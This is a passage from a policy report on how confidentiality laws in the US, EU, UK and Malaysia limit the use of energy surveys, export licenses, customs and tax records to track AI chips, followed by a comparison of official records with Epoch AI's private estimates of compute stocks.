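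The export law doesn't give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) access to federal tax returns or to companies' answers to Census Bureau surveys. A company's tax return may show how much it deducted for new accelerators, but officials may disclose it only as the tax code allows, and 13 USC 9 limits survey answers to statistical use. The Census Bureau also compiles statistics from export declarations, but a separate rule covers those, and BIS can use them to check shipments against licenses.

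Statistical agencies can obtain data more easily than they can share it. A US law from 2018 generally requires other agencies to give statistical agencies the data they request, unless a statute prohibits it. In the EU, Regulation 223/2009, the basic law on European statistics, gives national statistical offices a right to use administrative records free of charge. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 goes further and lets the Office for National Statistics require information from larger companies as well as public bodies. The office could therefore require an electricity supplier to provide its data center accounts, much as Ireland's CSO already gets meter readings from ESB Networks.

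### Using survey answers against the companies that gave them

The main US barrier to reuse is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). When an agency collects data only for statistics and promises confidentiality, CIPSEA forbids it to use the data for anything else (44 U.S.C. § 3572). The agency can release an identifiable answer for another purpose only if the respondent consents, the head of the agency approves and no other law prohibits it. An employee who knowingly leaks such an answer commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

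The ban is broad because the act's definition of "nonstatistical", which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reproduces, includes any administrative, regulatory or law enforcement use that affects a particular respondent. It also includes release under the Freedom of Information Act.

CIPSEA would cover the EIA's proposed data center survey, Form EIA-872, according to Voltgrid News, so BIS couldn't use the answers to enforce export controls. Suppose a company buys 10,000 accelerators for a site in Virginia that then reports 2 megawatts of IT power to the EIA, enough for about 1,400 H100s. The rest may be in storage, at another site or in China, but an EIA analyst who knew about the purchase could not alert BIS.

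Three energy laws from the 1970s also let the EIA share data, but Section 3564 of the same title of the U.S. Code removes those powers for answers that the agency has designated as statistical. A narrow exception lets the EIA give law enforcement an answer that is false, so that prosecutors can bring a case over the false statement itself. If the Virginia company had reported 14 megawatts to hide the missing chips, the EIA could refer the company to law enforcement for lying on the form.

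The EIA could avoid these limits by not making the promise. A statistical agency may collect data for other purposes if it keeps them clearly separate and notifies the public beforehand. The EIA already publishes each utility's answers to Form 861, the utilities' sales report. If it keeps doing so after Congress's recent changes to the form, the answers from a small rural utility with a single data center customer would in effect disclose that customer's electricity use.

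Supporters of the survey may expect more from it than CIPSEA allows. *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Elizabeth Warren's office, describes the information as necessary to hold data center companies accountable, including for their promises on power costs. Aggregates could show whether the industry's electricity use is outpacing its new supply, but not which of the seven companies that made those promises had broken them.

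The EU's rule is close to CIPSEA's. Regulation 223/2009 limits confidential statistical data to statistical use unless the respondent clearly consents to another use. Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 is less strict. Unlike CIPSEA, it allows disclosure for a criminal investigation or, in the interests of national security, to an intelligence service.

### The case for strict confidentiality

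The current version of CIPSEA includes a finding by Congress that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. This is a particular concern for data centers because a few companies account for much of the demand. Dominion Energy's seven largest data center customers in Virginia average about 10% each of its data center demand there. If one of them reported half its real use, the total would be about 5% too low, and people outside the company might not notice.

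EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that publishing valid figures on data centers would take a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation. A legal duty to answer can raise the response rate, but companies can still answer vaguely or carelessly when only they can check the answers. Companies also have a reason to mislead when a record has consequences for them, as the allegations about smuggling fronts in Nvidia's license applications suggest.

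Confidentiality also hinders enforcement less than it might seem to. CIPSEA protects the answers an agency holds, but BIS can still investigate the underlying facts. Section 4820 lets Commerce require books and records from anyone subject to export controls, so BIS could ask the Virginia company directly how many accelerators it has and where they are. However, BIS could not use the protected answers to identify which company to ask.

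In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* that census secrecy did not protect a company's own file copies of its census reports, which the Federal Trade Commission had demanded. Congress protected those copies the next year so that companies would not have to worry about keeping them. CIPSEA's main confidentiality section contains no equally explicit protection for copies, so a cautious data center operator might hesitate to calculate and record figures that it doesn't already keep.

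The argument for secrecy is weaker when a company seeks something from the government, such as a license or a tax exemption. The company has to provide information to get it, so the government has less need to offer secrecy in return. Applicants can still have a fair claim to protection from competitors, but that justifies delaying publication or removing prices, not keeping other agencies from using the data.

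Secrecy makes it harder for others to plan and do research. Maksimov writes that uncertainty about data centers leads grid operators to make conservative, expensive plans. Researchers without primary data have estimated that one language model query uses anywhere from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours of electricity.

### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

If an agency can't reuse an existing record, it has to ask companies again, and the Paperwork Reduction Act limits that too. The agency must normally publish its proposal, take comments for 60 days and then seek approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with a second round of comments. The government can't penalize anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid OMB number. Form EIA-872 is currently in its first comment period.

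The EIA tried a faster route for its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners by asking OMB for emergency approval on January 24. OMB agreed within days. The survey covered 82 mining companies (Rowe 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). Their first answers were due on February 23, and further answers would have been due monthly.

According to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024), the EIA justified rushing the survey by citing a risk of public harm. It said that a rising Bitcoin price might encourage more mining and that a cold spell had raised electricity demand. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council sued on February 22. They argued that mining would not worsen a shortage because miners are among the first customers to cut their electricity use in a cold spell.

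A judge issued a temporary restraining order the next day. It stopped the government from requiring the plaintiffs and the council's members to respond and from sharing answers it already had. OMB withdrew its approval three days later. In a settlement on March 1, the EIA agreed to destroy the answers and to go through ordinary notice and comment if it wanted similar data again.

According to NCLA's *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al*, the account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the EIA's request for cryptocurrency miners' electricity data was illegal because the agency used emergency approval without showing, as the law requires, that following the normal procedure would harm the public. The case was settled before any final ruling, so it did not establish that miners' electricity use is a trade secret or that the EIA may not ask for it. The EIA's basic authority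 is fairly clear, since a 1974 law lets the agency demand consumption data from major energy users, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office points out.

The EIA has moved more slowly with data centers. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, explained in the agency's letter to Warren that the 2026 pilots used an existing general approval for testing questionnaires, which requires answers to be voluntary. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers* quotes him as expecting a "patchwork quilt" of findings before a main survey. The pilots avoided another fight over emergency powers but delayed the first official survey until 2027.

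The Paperwork Reduction Act applies to requests sent to ten or more respondents. Nine companies could cover a large part of US AI compute, but an agency that questioned only those nine might still fall under the Act. OMB's rules presume that a request to all or most of an industry involves ten or more respondents, so the agency would have to show that its nine weren't most of the industry.

### Publishing license data

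Congress made US export license data secret in 1979, a year after a federal appeals court ruled that the export law did not specifically exempt such data from the Freedom of Information Act. Members argued that export filings contained customers' names and prices, which foreign competitors could exploit without having to reveal similar information themselves. Under the present law, license files stay confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

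Commerce must provide these records to Congress when a committee's chair or ranking minority member requests them. Neither the committee nor any member may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The November 2026 tables of Nvidia's and AMD's applications became public through a committee, not through BIS.

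The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), Public Law 119-34, requires a yearly report to Congress on license applications and end-use checks. The first was due by August 19, 2026. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that Congress could already request all of this information.

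| | Yearly report under Public Law 119-34 | Request by a chair or ranking member |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Those in countries under a US arms embargo that are also on the Entity List or the Military End User List | Any buyer |
| Contents | Applicant, item, end user, location, estimated value, decision and date | Whatever is in the file |
| Number of chips | Not required | Usually in the application |
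| Public release | Totals only | Only if the full committee decides |

The law's definition of a buyer is the main obstacle to using these reports to estimate AI compute. It excludes a Chinese internet company on neither list, even if the company orders 75,000 accelerators, and it excludes a company on one of the lists that is located in Malaysia. For covered buyers, the report must include a dollar value but need not include a quantity, so an analyst would have to assume a price per chip. The public totals could combine accelerators with machine tools and aircraft parts. The duty to report also depends on whether Congress provides the money.

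### Why sea cargo is public and air cargo is not

Under a provision cited in a court ruling on Justia, export declarations are confidential unless the government finds that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. Import entries are also confidential. The public can still see some individual shipments, because ships arriving in the United States must carry a manifest, part of which is public. The public fields listed in the U.S. Code are the importer, the shipper, the general character of the cargo, the number of packages, the gross weight, the ship, the ports and the country of origin.

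Aircraft manifests contain the same kind of information but are not public. The Second Circuit decided the question in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020), after two trade data companies, Panjiva and ImportGenius, requested air manifests and sued.

The dispute over whether aircraft manifests are public came from a drafting error. Congress made ship manifests public in 1984. In July 1996 it changed the words "such manifest" to "such vessel or aircraft manifest". Three months later, in a law meant to correct errors, it tried to replace "such manifest", which was no longer in the text, with "a vessel manifest". The official code now contains the words "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest", with a footnote confirming that the repetition is in the original. The court had to determine what the text was before interpreting it, and it agreed with the government that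 only ship manifests are public.

The exclusion of air cargo matters for AI chips because suppliers often fly accelerators, which are light for their value. The tariff law defines a vessel as a craft that travels on water, which also excludes the trucks and trains that bring servers from Mexico. Public manifests therefore miss much of the traffic on the two most important routes into the country. ImportGenius, one of the companies that lost the case, could trace Megaspeed's purchases in Indonesia more easily than it could trace a planeload of servers landing in Texas.

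An importer can ask customs to hide its name and its shippers' names in sea manifests. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the request needs no particular form, and the protection lasts two years and can be renewed. Manifests also don't list the price, chip model or tariff code, although weight can be a clue.

The US government has detailed data on air cargo. CBP's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)*, a 2025 rule meant to keep dangerous cargo off aircraft, requires more information on each shipment before a plane leaves for the United States. Congress could make air manifests public by correcting one sentence of the tariff law, though shippers would object that lists of planes carrying $100 million of chips would help thieves.

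### Trade secrets and grid security

Records that have no secrecy law of their own may still fall under the Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It is enough that the company customarily keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

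A list of the accelerators in a building would usually meet that test, but a company that had announced its GPU count in a press release would have trouble claiming the number was confidential. The federal act doesn't apply to counties or state agencies, which follow their own states' laws. This is one reason analysts can get an air permit in one state and not in another. Local tax returns are more uniformly private. Virginia, for example, makes it a misdemeanor for a local tax official to reveal what a business reported, although assessments of land and buildings are public.

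Since 2015 federal law has also exempted grid records that contain "critical electric infrastructure information" from public disclosure. FERC's related rules protect engineering and design details that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that only gives a facility's general location. The diagram of a data center's substation can therefore be secret even when the data center's county and megawatts are public. When grid operators withhold a customer's megawatts, they usually do so because their own rules treat the figure as commercially confidential.

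### Publication in Europe and Britain

EU law requires data center operators to publish their energy figures, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. The regulation that set up the European database keeps each site's figures confidential and provides for publishing totals by country and for the whole EU. The public part of the database therefore does not show how much electricity an individual data center uses.

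Environmental law offers a partial way around this. Under a 2003 EU directive, authorities can't refuse a request for information on emissions into the environment on the grounds of commercial confidentiality. A data center that runs on its own gas plant has emissions that closely follow its electricity use. Suppose the plant emits 200,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year at an assumed 0.45 tons per megawatt-hour:

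200,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 444,000 megawatt-hours a year, or an average of about 51 megawatts

The method fails for a site that buys its power from the grid, because the emissions occur at someone else's power station.

Customs files in the EU are under professional secrecy, so officials generally can't reveal what a named company imported without its permission. In Britain, it is a crime for staff of HM Revenue and Customs, which handles both tax and customs, to disclose information about an identifiable taxpayer without authority. However, the agency publishes the names of importers and the product codes under which they import, without values or quantities. An analyst could use this to list the British companies that import servers, then look for those that also own data centers. The United States has no equivalent official list for goods that arrive by air.

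### Sending records to another government

The confidentiality section of the US export law has rules on disclosing license files to the public, Congress, congressional auditors and federal agencies, but none that specifically allows disclosure to foreign governments. It also protects information that the United States obtains or provides under an international agreement. If Taiwan gave BIS a list of its server exporters under such an agreement, the list would be as confidential as an American license.

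Customs authorities have more developed channels for sharing records. The United States has mutual assistance agreements with dozens of countries that let one customs authority ask another for documents or help with an investigation. The authority that receives the information can generally use it only for customs enforcement unless the other side consents to other uses. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement provides a basic version of this for its members. A customs authority that has checked a declaration and still has reasonable grounds to doubt it can ask its counterpart for the matching declaration. It must keep the answer confidential and use it only for the stated purpose.

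That procedure suits a single suspicious shipment, such as the servers that Malaysian inspectors found declared as computer components. It would not let Malaysia request every Chinese import entry for servers to explain the $3 billion gap between the two countries' figures. The EU's customs code also requires an international agreement with adequate data protection before confidential data can go to countries outside the EU.

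Since 1990 the United States and Canada have exchanged import records in bulk, and each uses the other's records to calculate its exports there. Import records tend to be more complete than export records because importers have to pay duty and customs officers check them. The same arrangement between Malaysia and China would improve Malaysia's export figures, but mirror statistics would no longer provide evidence because both countries' figures would come from the same records.

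Malaysia's difficulties begin before any exchange with another government. The Rakyat Post reports that the government has admitted it lacks specific laws to stop the physical re-export of chips. This seems to conflict with the permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025 for exports of advanced US chips. A likely explanation is that the government introduced the permit under a catch-all clause in its Strategic Trade Act while still considering whether to add the chips to the act's list of controlled goods. Such a clause makes it harder to prosecute a trader who claims not to have known that it applied.

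The gap helps explain why the trade minister asked Nvidia who its Malaysian buyers are and how it checks customers. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters have to collect information about how Malaysian data centers screen their customers, so American suppliers may know more about some of these data centers than the ministry does. Nvidia can share its own sales records without breaching customs secrecy, but contracts and privacy law may limit what it discloses about the buyers' customers.

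### Lawful ways to combine records

The most promising way to use confidential records together is to link them inside a statistical agency. A linkage of import entries with answers to Form EIA-872 might work like this:

1. Customs and the EIA each replace the company's tax number with a code, using the same secret key.
2. A small team matches the codes without seeing the companies' names.
3. The team calculates what it needs from the matched records.
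4. The agency publishes totals and deletes or locks away the linked file.

Such a link could help estimate the share of computing power that goes to AI, which is the figure electricity estimates lack most. Suppose a company reports 50 megawatts of IT capacity and its import entries show $1 billion of AI servers. At an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, it has 25,000 accelerators. At Meta's planning figure of 1.39 kilowatts each, they need about 35 megawatts, so the AI share is roughly 70%. The agency could average this share over many companies without revealing any one company's figure.

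The link would fail for any company that buys servers from a distributor, because the import entry would have the distributor's tax number. US law could also restrict the link, because it lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the BLS share business data with one another for statistics, but not with the EIA. The EIA can appoint outside staff as its agents, who then come under the same oath and criminal penalties as its own staff, so Census employees could still do the matching on its behalf.

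Publishing only totals does not always keep an operator's figures confidential. If operator A uses 8 terawatt-hours in a state, operator B uses 1.5 and all the others use 0.5, B can subtract its own use from the published total of 10 and conclude that A uses at most 8.5, which is about 6% above the true figure. Statistical agencies commonly withhold a total if one contributor could estimate another's figure this closely. They then have to withhold at least one other state's figure so that nobody can recover the missing one by subtraction. Tables by state may therefore lack figures for the states with the largest AI data centers.

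Approved researchers can use confidential EIA data that the public can't see. PRIA's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data* (2025) summarizes the procedure. Researchers apply through a portal that several statistical agencies share and explain why public data isn't enough. Their institution signs an agreement with the EIA. Each team member completes confidentiality training, signs a declaration that includes a statement of US citizenship, and may have to pass a background check. Those who use the data onsite work at the agency's headquarters in Washington. The EIA expects about 20 applications a year, so this route can support a few studies but not a monthly count of accelerators.

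Congress can get license files for any purpose within a committee's jurisdiction, while CIPSEA preserves its access to survey data for statistical purposes, including oversight of the statistical agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, can also use license files but may not publish confidential details from them. After Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, Republicans will still be able to request license files, because that right also belongs to a committee's ranking minority member. The Democratic majority will control the committee vote on making the files public.

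Consent is the simplest permission to obtain but the least likely to produce complete data. In Texas, six of more than 400 projects volunteered. A new statute could open records without consent. H.R. 9183, the bill on yearly environmental reports from large AI sites, would have the Environmental Protection Agency post the reports online without confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast. If companies could claim that exception for electricity use and hardware, the public version would be of little use for estimating compute. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal to ban secrecy agreements between data center developers and public officials. The ban would help analysts find out who is behind a project while the county is still considering it. Bills pending in the current Congress lapse when it ends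 on January 3, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

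## How official records compare with private estimates

The law keeps most government files closed, so nearly every published figure for AI compute is a private estimate. The most detailed come from Epoch AI. Official records could test weak points in its methods, though often not the ones a government would expect.

### Chip sales from company revenue

Epoch AI starts from what a chip designer earns. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but rarely the number of chips. Epoch AI splits the revenue by chip model, relying mostly on what executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated price:

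chips sold = hardware revenue × model's share ÷ price per chip

In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. About 97% of that was hardware (the rest was software and cloud services), and the H100 and H200 made up roughly 80% of sales. At $28,200 per chip, Epoch AI's middle price for 2024:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

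The quarterly rows in Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 2.7 million chips for calendar 2024. The estimate depends most on the assumed price. Epoch AI thinks the 2024 average was between $25,000 and $32,000 per chip, which would give 3.2 million chips at the lower price or 2.5 million at the higher one. The published ranges reflect this kind of uncertainty, as in the first quarter of 2024, when the estimate is 551,000 chips with a 90% range of 467,000 to 647,000.

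Nvidia has provided one good test of private estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell total was 3 million packages.

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's statement | Difference |
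|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The 2% gap understates the model's error, because counting too few Blackwells partly offsets counting too many Hoppers. A Blackwell in Nvidia's usual rack has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so the missing Blackwells represent more compute than the extra Hoppers. In H100-equivalents, the model is about 7% too low, which is still close.

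The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it looks. Huang said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's figures implied Hopper revenue of about $126 billion, which at $25,000 each would have meant 5 million chips. Epoch AI raised its price assumptions partly because of Huang's statement, so its Hopper figure should be close to his, and the Blackwell comparison is a fairer test.

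### Chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so those chips have no sales revenue or market price. Epoch AI uses the accounts of Broadcom, which has them made. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2024 was $12.2 billion, and 65% to 70% of that came from custom accelerators. Subtracting what Meta paid leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. Epoch AI then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit to get the price. With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ 0.4 = $2,500.

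Private estimates can be wrong by a large margin. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI had already said it was least confident in its Trainium estimate.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Another method, used by Epoch AI, is to estimate the supply of three things that every leading accelerator needs: advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and the memory itself. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 400,000 wafers at an assumed $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Across the four quarters of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

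Epoch AI estimates how much of the supply each designer used by multiplying its own sales estimates by the amount of material in each chip. Errors in the sales estimates therefore carry over to the shares, so the shares are not an independent count of chips.

Supply figures can still set an upper limit on chip production. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from roughly 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a month at the end of 2025, for a total of about 645,000 wafers in 2025. If each wafer held 15 Blackwell-sized packages (an illustrative figure), TSMC could have packaged about 9.7 million, equivalent to about 24 million H100s (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, so this limit could rule out only a very large overestimate.

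Estimates based on factory output include chips that Nvidia has made but not sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for China. Counts based on revenue left out these chips, and customs data would have too if the chips hadn't crossed a border.

### From single sites to totals

Permits and satellite images give estimates for individual data centers, such as Google's building in Omaha. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is a larger test of these estimates. Amazon said the site had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in October 2025 and planned for a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated 714,000 in late December, mostly from satellite images.

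Extending the site estimates to all of Amazon's chips introduced more error. Epoch AI added 320,000 chips at a site in Mississippi, then assumed that the two sites held 70% to 85% of the Trainium2s that the AI company Anthropic uses, and that Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of them all. With the midpoints:

(714,000 + 320,000) ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.8 million

Epoch AI's simulation gave 1.9 million chips, about a third more than Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. Chip counts at large sites are good evidence for a minimum, but an analyst who scales them up to estimate the total is mostly guessing what share of chips is elsewhere.

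Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that the sites in Epoch AI's data center catalog hold 15% of the world's AI compute, although the catalog covers only large and visible sites.

### Which official record could fill which gap

| Weak point of private estimates | Official record that could help | Main limit of that record |
|---|---|---|
| Location: few chips have a known address | Energy reports, air permits, PJM's registry | They give power, not chips |
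| Resale: sales data end with the first buyer | Export reports to BIS, end-use checks, Malaysian permits | They miss false declarations |
| Chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves | Import entries, local returns on equipment cost | No category for accelerators |
| Dependence on company statements | Nvidia's and AMD's US delivery counts in license applications | A few models; confidential |
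| Chips that are sold but not running | Electricity meters | They don't separate AI from other computing |

Nvidia has never published separate sales figures for the H100 and H200, so Epoch AI combines them. The delivery counts in H200 license applications could show how many of those chips were H200s. BIS has these counts, at least for the months in which Nvidia applied, but private analysts do not.

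Ownership is a middle case. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's compute to an owner. Epoch AI puts the share of the five largest cloud and internet companies at 71% in late 2025. But Epoch AI (2026) assigns owners partly by rule, counting every TPU as Google's, every Trainium as Amazon's and every Huawei Ascend as China's. These rules are sensible now, but the TPU rule will fail once Broadcom sells TPUs to outside customers, as it plans to. County tax returns would show the change only where the new owner files a return.

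The law requires listed companies to publish accounts, and some of these include unit sales. The Chinese chipmaker Cambricon's annual report gives sales of 117,436 units in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of these were accelerators, after excluding small embedded chips. If securities regulators required Nvidia and Broadcom to report unit sales, estimators would no longer have to guess chip prices, and their estimates would improve more than they would from any customs reform.

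### Should governments track chips or power?

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of data centers because a country could split a banned training run among sites too small to find by their power use. If the run needed 100,000 H100s, the country could spread them across 20 sites of 5,000, each needing only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use.

The 6-megawatt figure is about right. At the 1.39 kilowatts per H100 in Meta's plans, 5,000 H100s need about 7 megawatts before cooling. The argument is stronger for newer chips, since 2,000 GB200s have the same computing power as those H100s and need about 3.5 megawatts. Either site would be far below the 50 or 75 megawatts at which American grid operators apply their large-load rules.

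A site that size would still be large enough for an energy survey, however. An honest operator with 5,000 H100s would have to report to the EU's database and probably to the EIA under its proposed form. The argument therefore applies to states that hide sites, not to governments counting what companies run openly. Scher and Thiergart accept this and write that data centers may be a sufficient target for domestic regulation.

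Chips are also hard to track once they leave the factory. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100 equivalents, enough to fill more than 130 sites of 5,000 H100s each. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to follow each chip from the fabrication plant, which would make new chips easier to track but do little for the millions already sold. No existing government record follows chips this way.

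Some researchers, including Wasil, Reed and colleagues, whom Scher and Thiergart cite, have suggested power as a way to find secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten tested how far that goes at different sizes:

| Size of site | Approximate power | How many other places look similar |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and crypto mines |
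| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Millions of commercial customers in the US alone |

Inspectors could check a list of a thousand or so sites, but they can't tell from a steady load of 10 megawatts whether a building holds accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat power as a complement to satellite images. They use the description "a confirmation tool, not a search tool" only for vibration, noise and electromagnetic sensors, which have to be near the suspected site. Satellite images have the same lower limit as power. In one researcher's test, a program that classified such images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-H100e limit depends on this very small sample.

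The two sides mostly agree about the largest sites. Scher and Thiergart concede that searching for data centers may work for those with more than 50,000 chips. 50,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts of IT power, close to the size at which a Texas developer has to enter ERCOT's large-load process. A later treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes power monitoring among its ways of locating chips.

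Power is a weaker signal where a site has its own gas plant or where, as in Texas, speculative requests make real projects hard to identify. Utilities hold data on metered load, which is much better than requested load for finding sites.

### The United States in 2025, counted three ways

Researchers can check trade, power and sales figures against one another if they use each for the part of the stock-and-flow identity it measures best. For the United States in 2025, power data give an estimate of the compute running at the start of the year, trade data give the compute that arrived during the year, and private sales data give both.

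The sales in Epoch AI's table add up to 5.0 million H100e worldwide from the start of 2022 through September 2024. If chips start work one quarter after they are sold, as Epoch AI assumes, all of these were running at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's 72% share for the United States gives an American total of 3.6 million. Cumulative worldwide sales reached about 6.9 million by the end of 2024, assuming that AMD, Huawei and Amazon sold as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, and about 20 million a year later. The same American share of the 13.1 million added in 2025 is about 9.4 million.

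The 403 sites in the Harvard-led study could have held about 2.2 million H100 equivalents in the year to April 2025 if 30% of their IT power went to AI. Those sites used about two-thirds of the electricity that the International Energy Agency attributes to American hyperscale data centers. Scaling up to the agency's total gives 3.2 million. No official meter total exists for the whole country, so this power-based figure is also a private estimate.

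**Trade.** Horwich gives $379 billion for AI-related imports in 2025. If they grew 73% from 2023, like Waugh's whole basket, the increase was about $160 billion. Suppose 80% of the increase was AI servers, at $45,000 per GB200 and 2.5 H100e each:

$160 billion × 0.80 ÷ $45,000 × 2.5 ≈ 7.1 million H100e

| | Private sales | Other source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at the start of 2025 | 3.6 million | Power: 3.2 million | −11% |
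| Added during 2025 | 9.4 million | Trade: 7.1 million | −24% |

The match at the start of the year only weakly supports either figure, because the power estimate depends on the AI share. The estimate would be 2.1 million with a share of 20% and 4.3 million with a share of 40%.

The trade gap is more informative because it has a likely cause. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google spent about $12.5 billion on TPUs in 2025, and Amazon added about 1.1 million Trainium2s at roughly $4,000 each. Together that is about $17 billion of hardware at about $6,000 per H100e, compared with $18,000 per H100e for a GB200. If customs recorded these chips at cost, the $17 billion represents 2.8 million H100e, not the 0.9 million that the formula gives. Correcting this raises the trade estimate to about 9.0 million, close to the sales figure.

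That agreement is sensitive to the assumed AI share of the import growth, and cutting the share to 60% lowers the corrected estimate to about 7.2 million. The sales figure is also not fully independent of the trade data, because Epoch AI's estimate of the American share draws on customs records, although its world total does not.

A gap that survives such corrections points to different causes depending on which source is out of line:

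| Pattern | Likely cause | Record to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Sales higher than trade and power | Chips in storage or another country, or too high a US share | Export declarations and reports to BIS |
| Trade higher than sales | Chips that crossed the border twice, or ordinary servers | Exports to Mexico and re-exports |
| Sales and trade agree, power lower | Chips waiting for electricity, or on-site generation | Approvals to switch on, air permits |
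| Power higher than sales and trade | Too high an AI share | Server data from an energy survey |

Averaging the three figures would hide this information and wouldn't give a better estimate, because two of them treat a TPU as if it were a GB200 and the third doesn't.

### Replace, check or add nothing

Official records currently add almost nothing to private estimates of the world total. No government has records of every chip, and the private count came within about 7% of Nvidia's own figures for Nvidia's chips. Taiwan's export records could be used to check the count if Taiwan classified accelerators separately. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the hardware needs more than 10 gigawatts, but that figure can't be used as a check because Epoch AI estimates it from the chips, so any error in the chip count would carry over.

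Official records can be used to check private estimates of national compute stocks, and in some countries they could replace them. For Malaysia, American and Malaysian records of arrivals and departures could give a better total than an estimate based on a share of world sales. Replacing the US estimate would require linking import entries with energy survey answers. For China, US licenses cover only part of the supply, and the Commerce Department's low figure for Huawei's output is a reason not to prefer a number just because it is official.

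For individual sites, official records should replace private estimates of power and opening dates. An operator's energy report or the equipment list in an air permit is better evidence than an analyst's count of fans in a satellite image. Private analysts still have to infer which chips are inside, and they still need images where permits are secret or operators don't file reports.

Private estimates are least reliable on who uses the compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI converts OpenAI's annual power figures into chips by assuming that the company's purchases match Nvidia's sales mix. Cloud bills would replace these guesses, but no government collects them. In February 2027, license applications may become the better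 source on Chinese companies that rent compute abroad, but existing official records add nothing about other users.

Forecasts need both private estimates and official records, but for different years. Epoch AI reports that analysts expect TSMC's packaging capacity to grow from 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. That limits how many accelerators companies can install in 2027, regardless of how much capacity is waiting for a grid connection. Packaging plans don't extend to 2030, but forecasters can use signed power contracts and approved grid connections to check whether there would be enough power that year for the chips in a private forecast.
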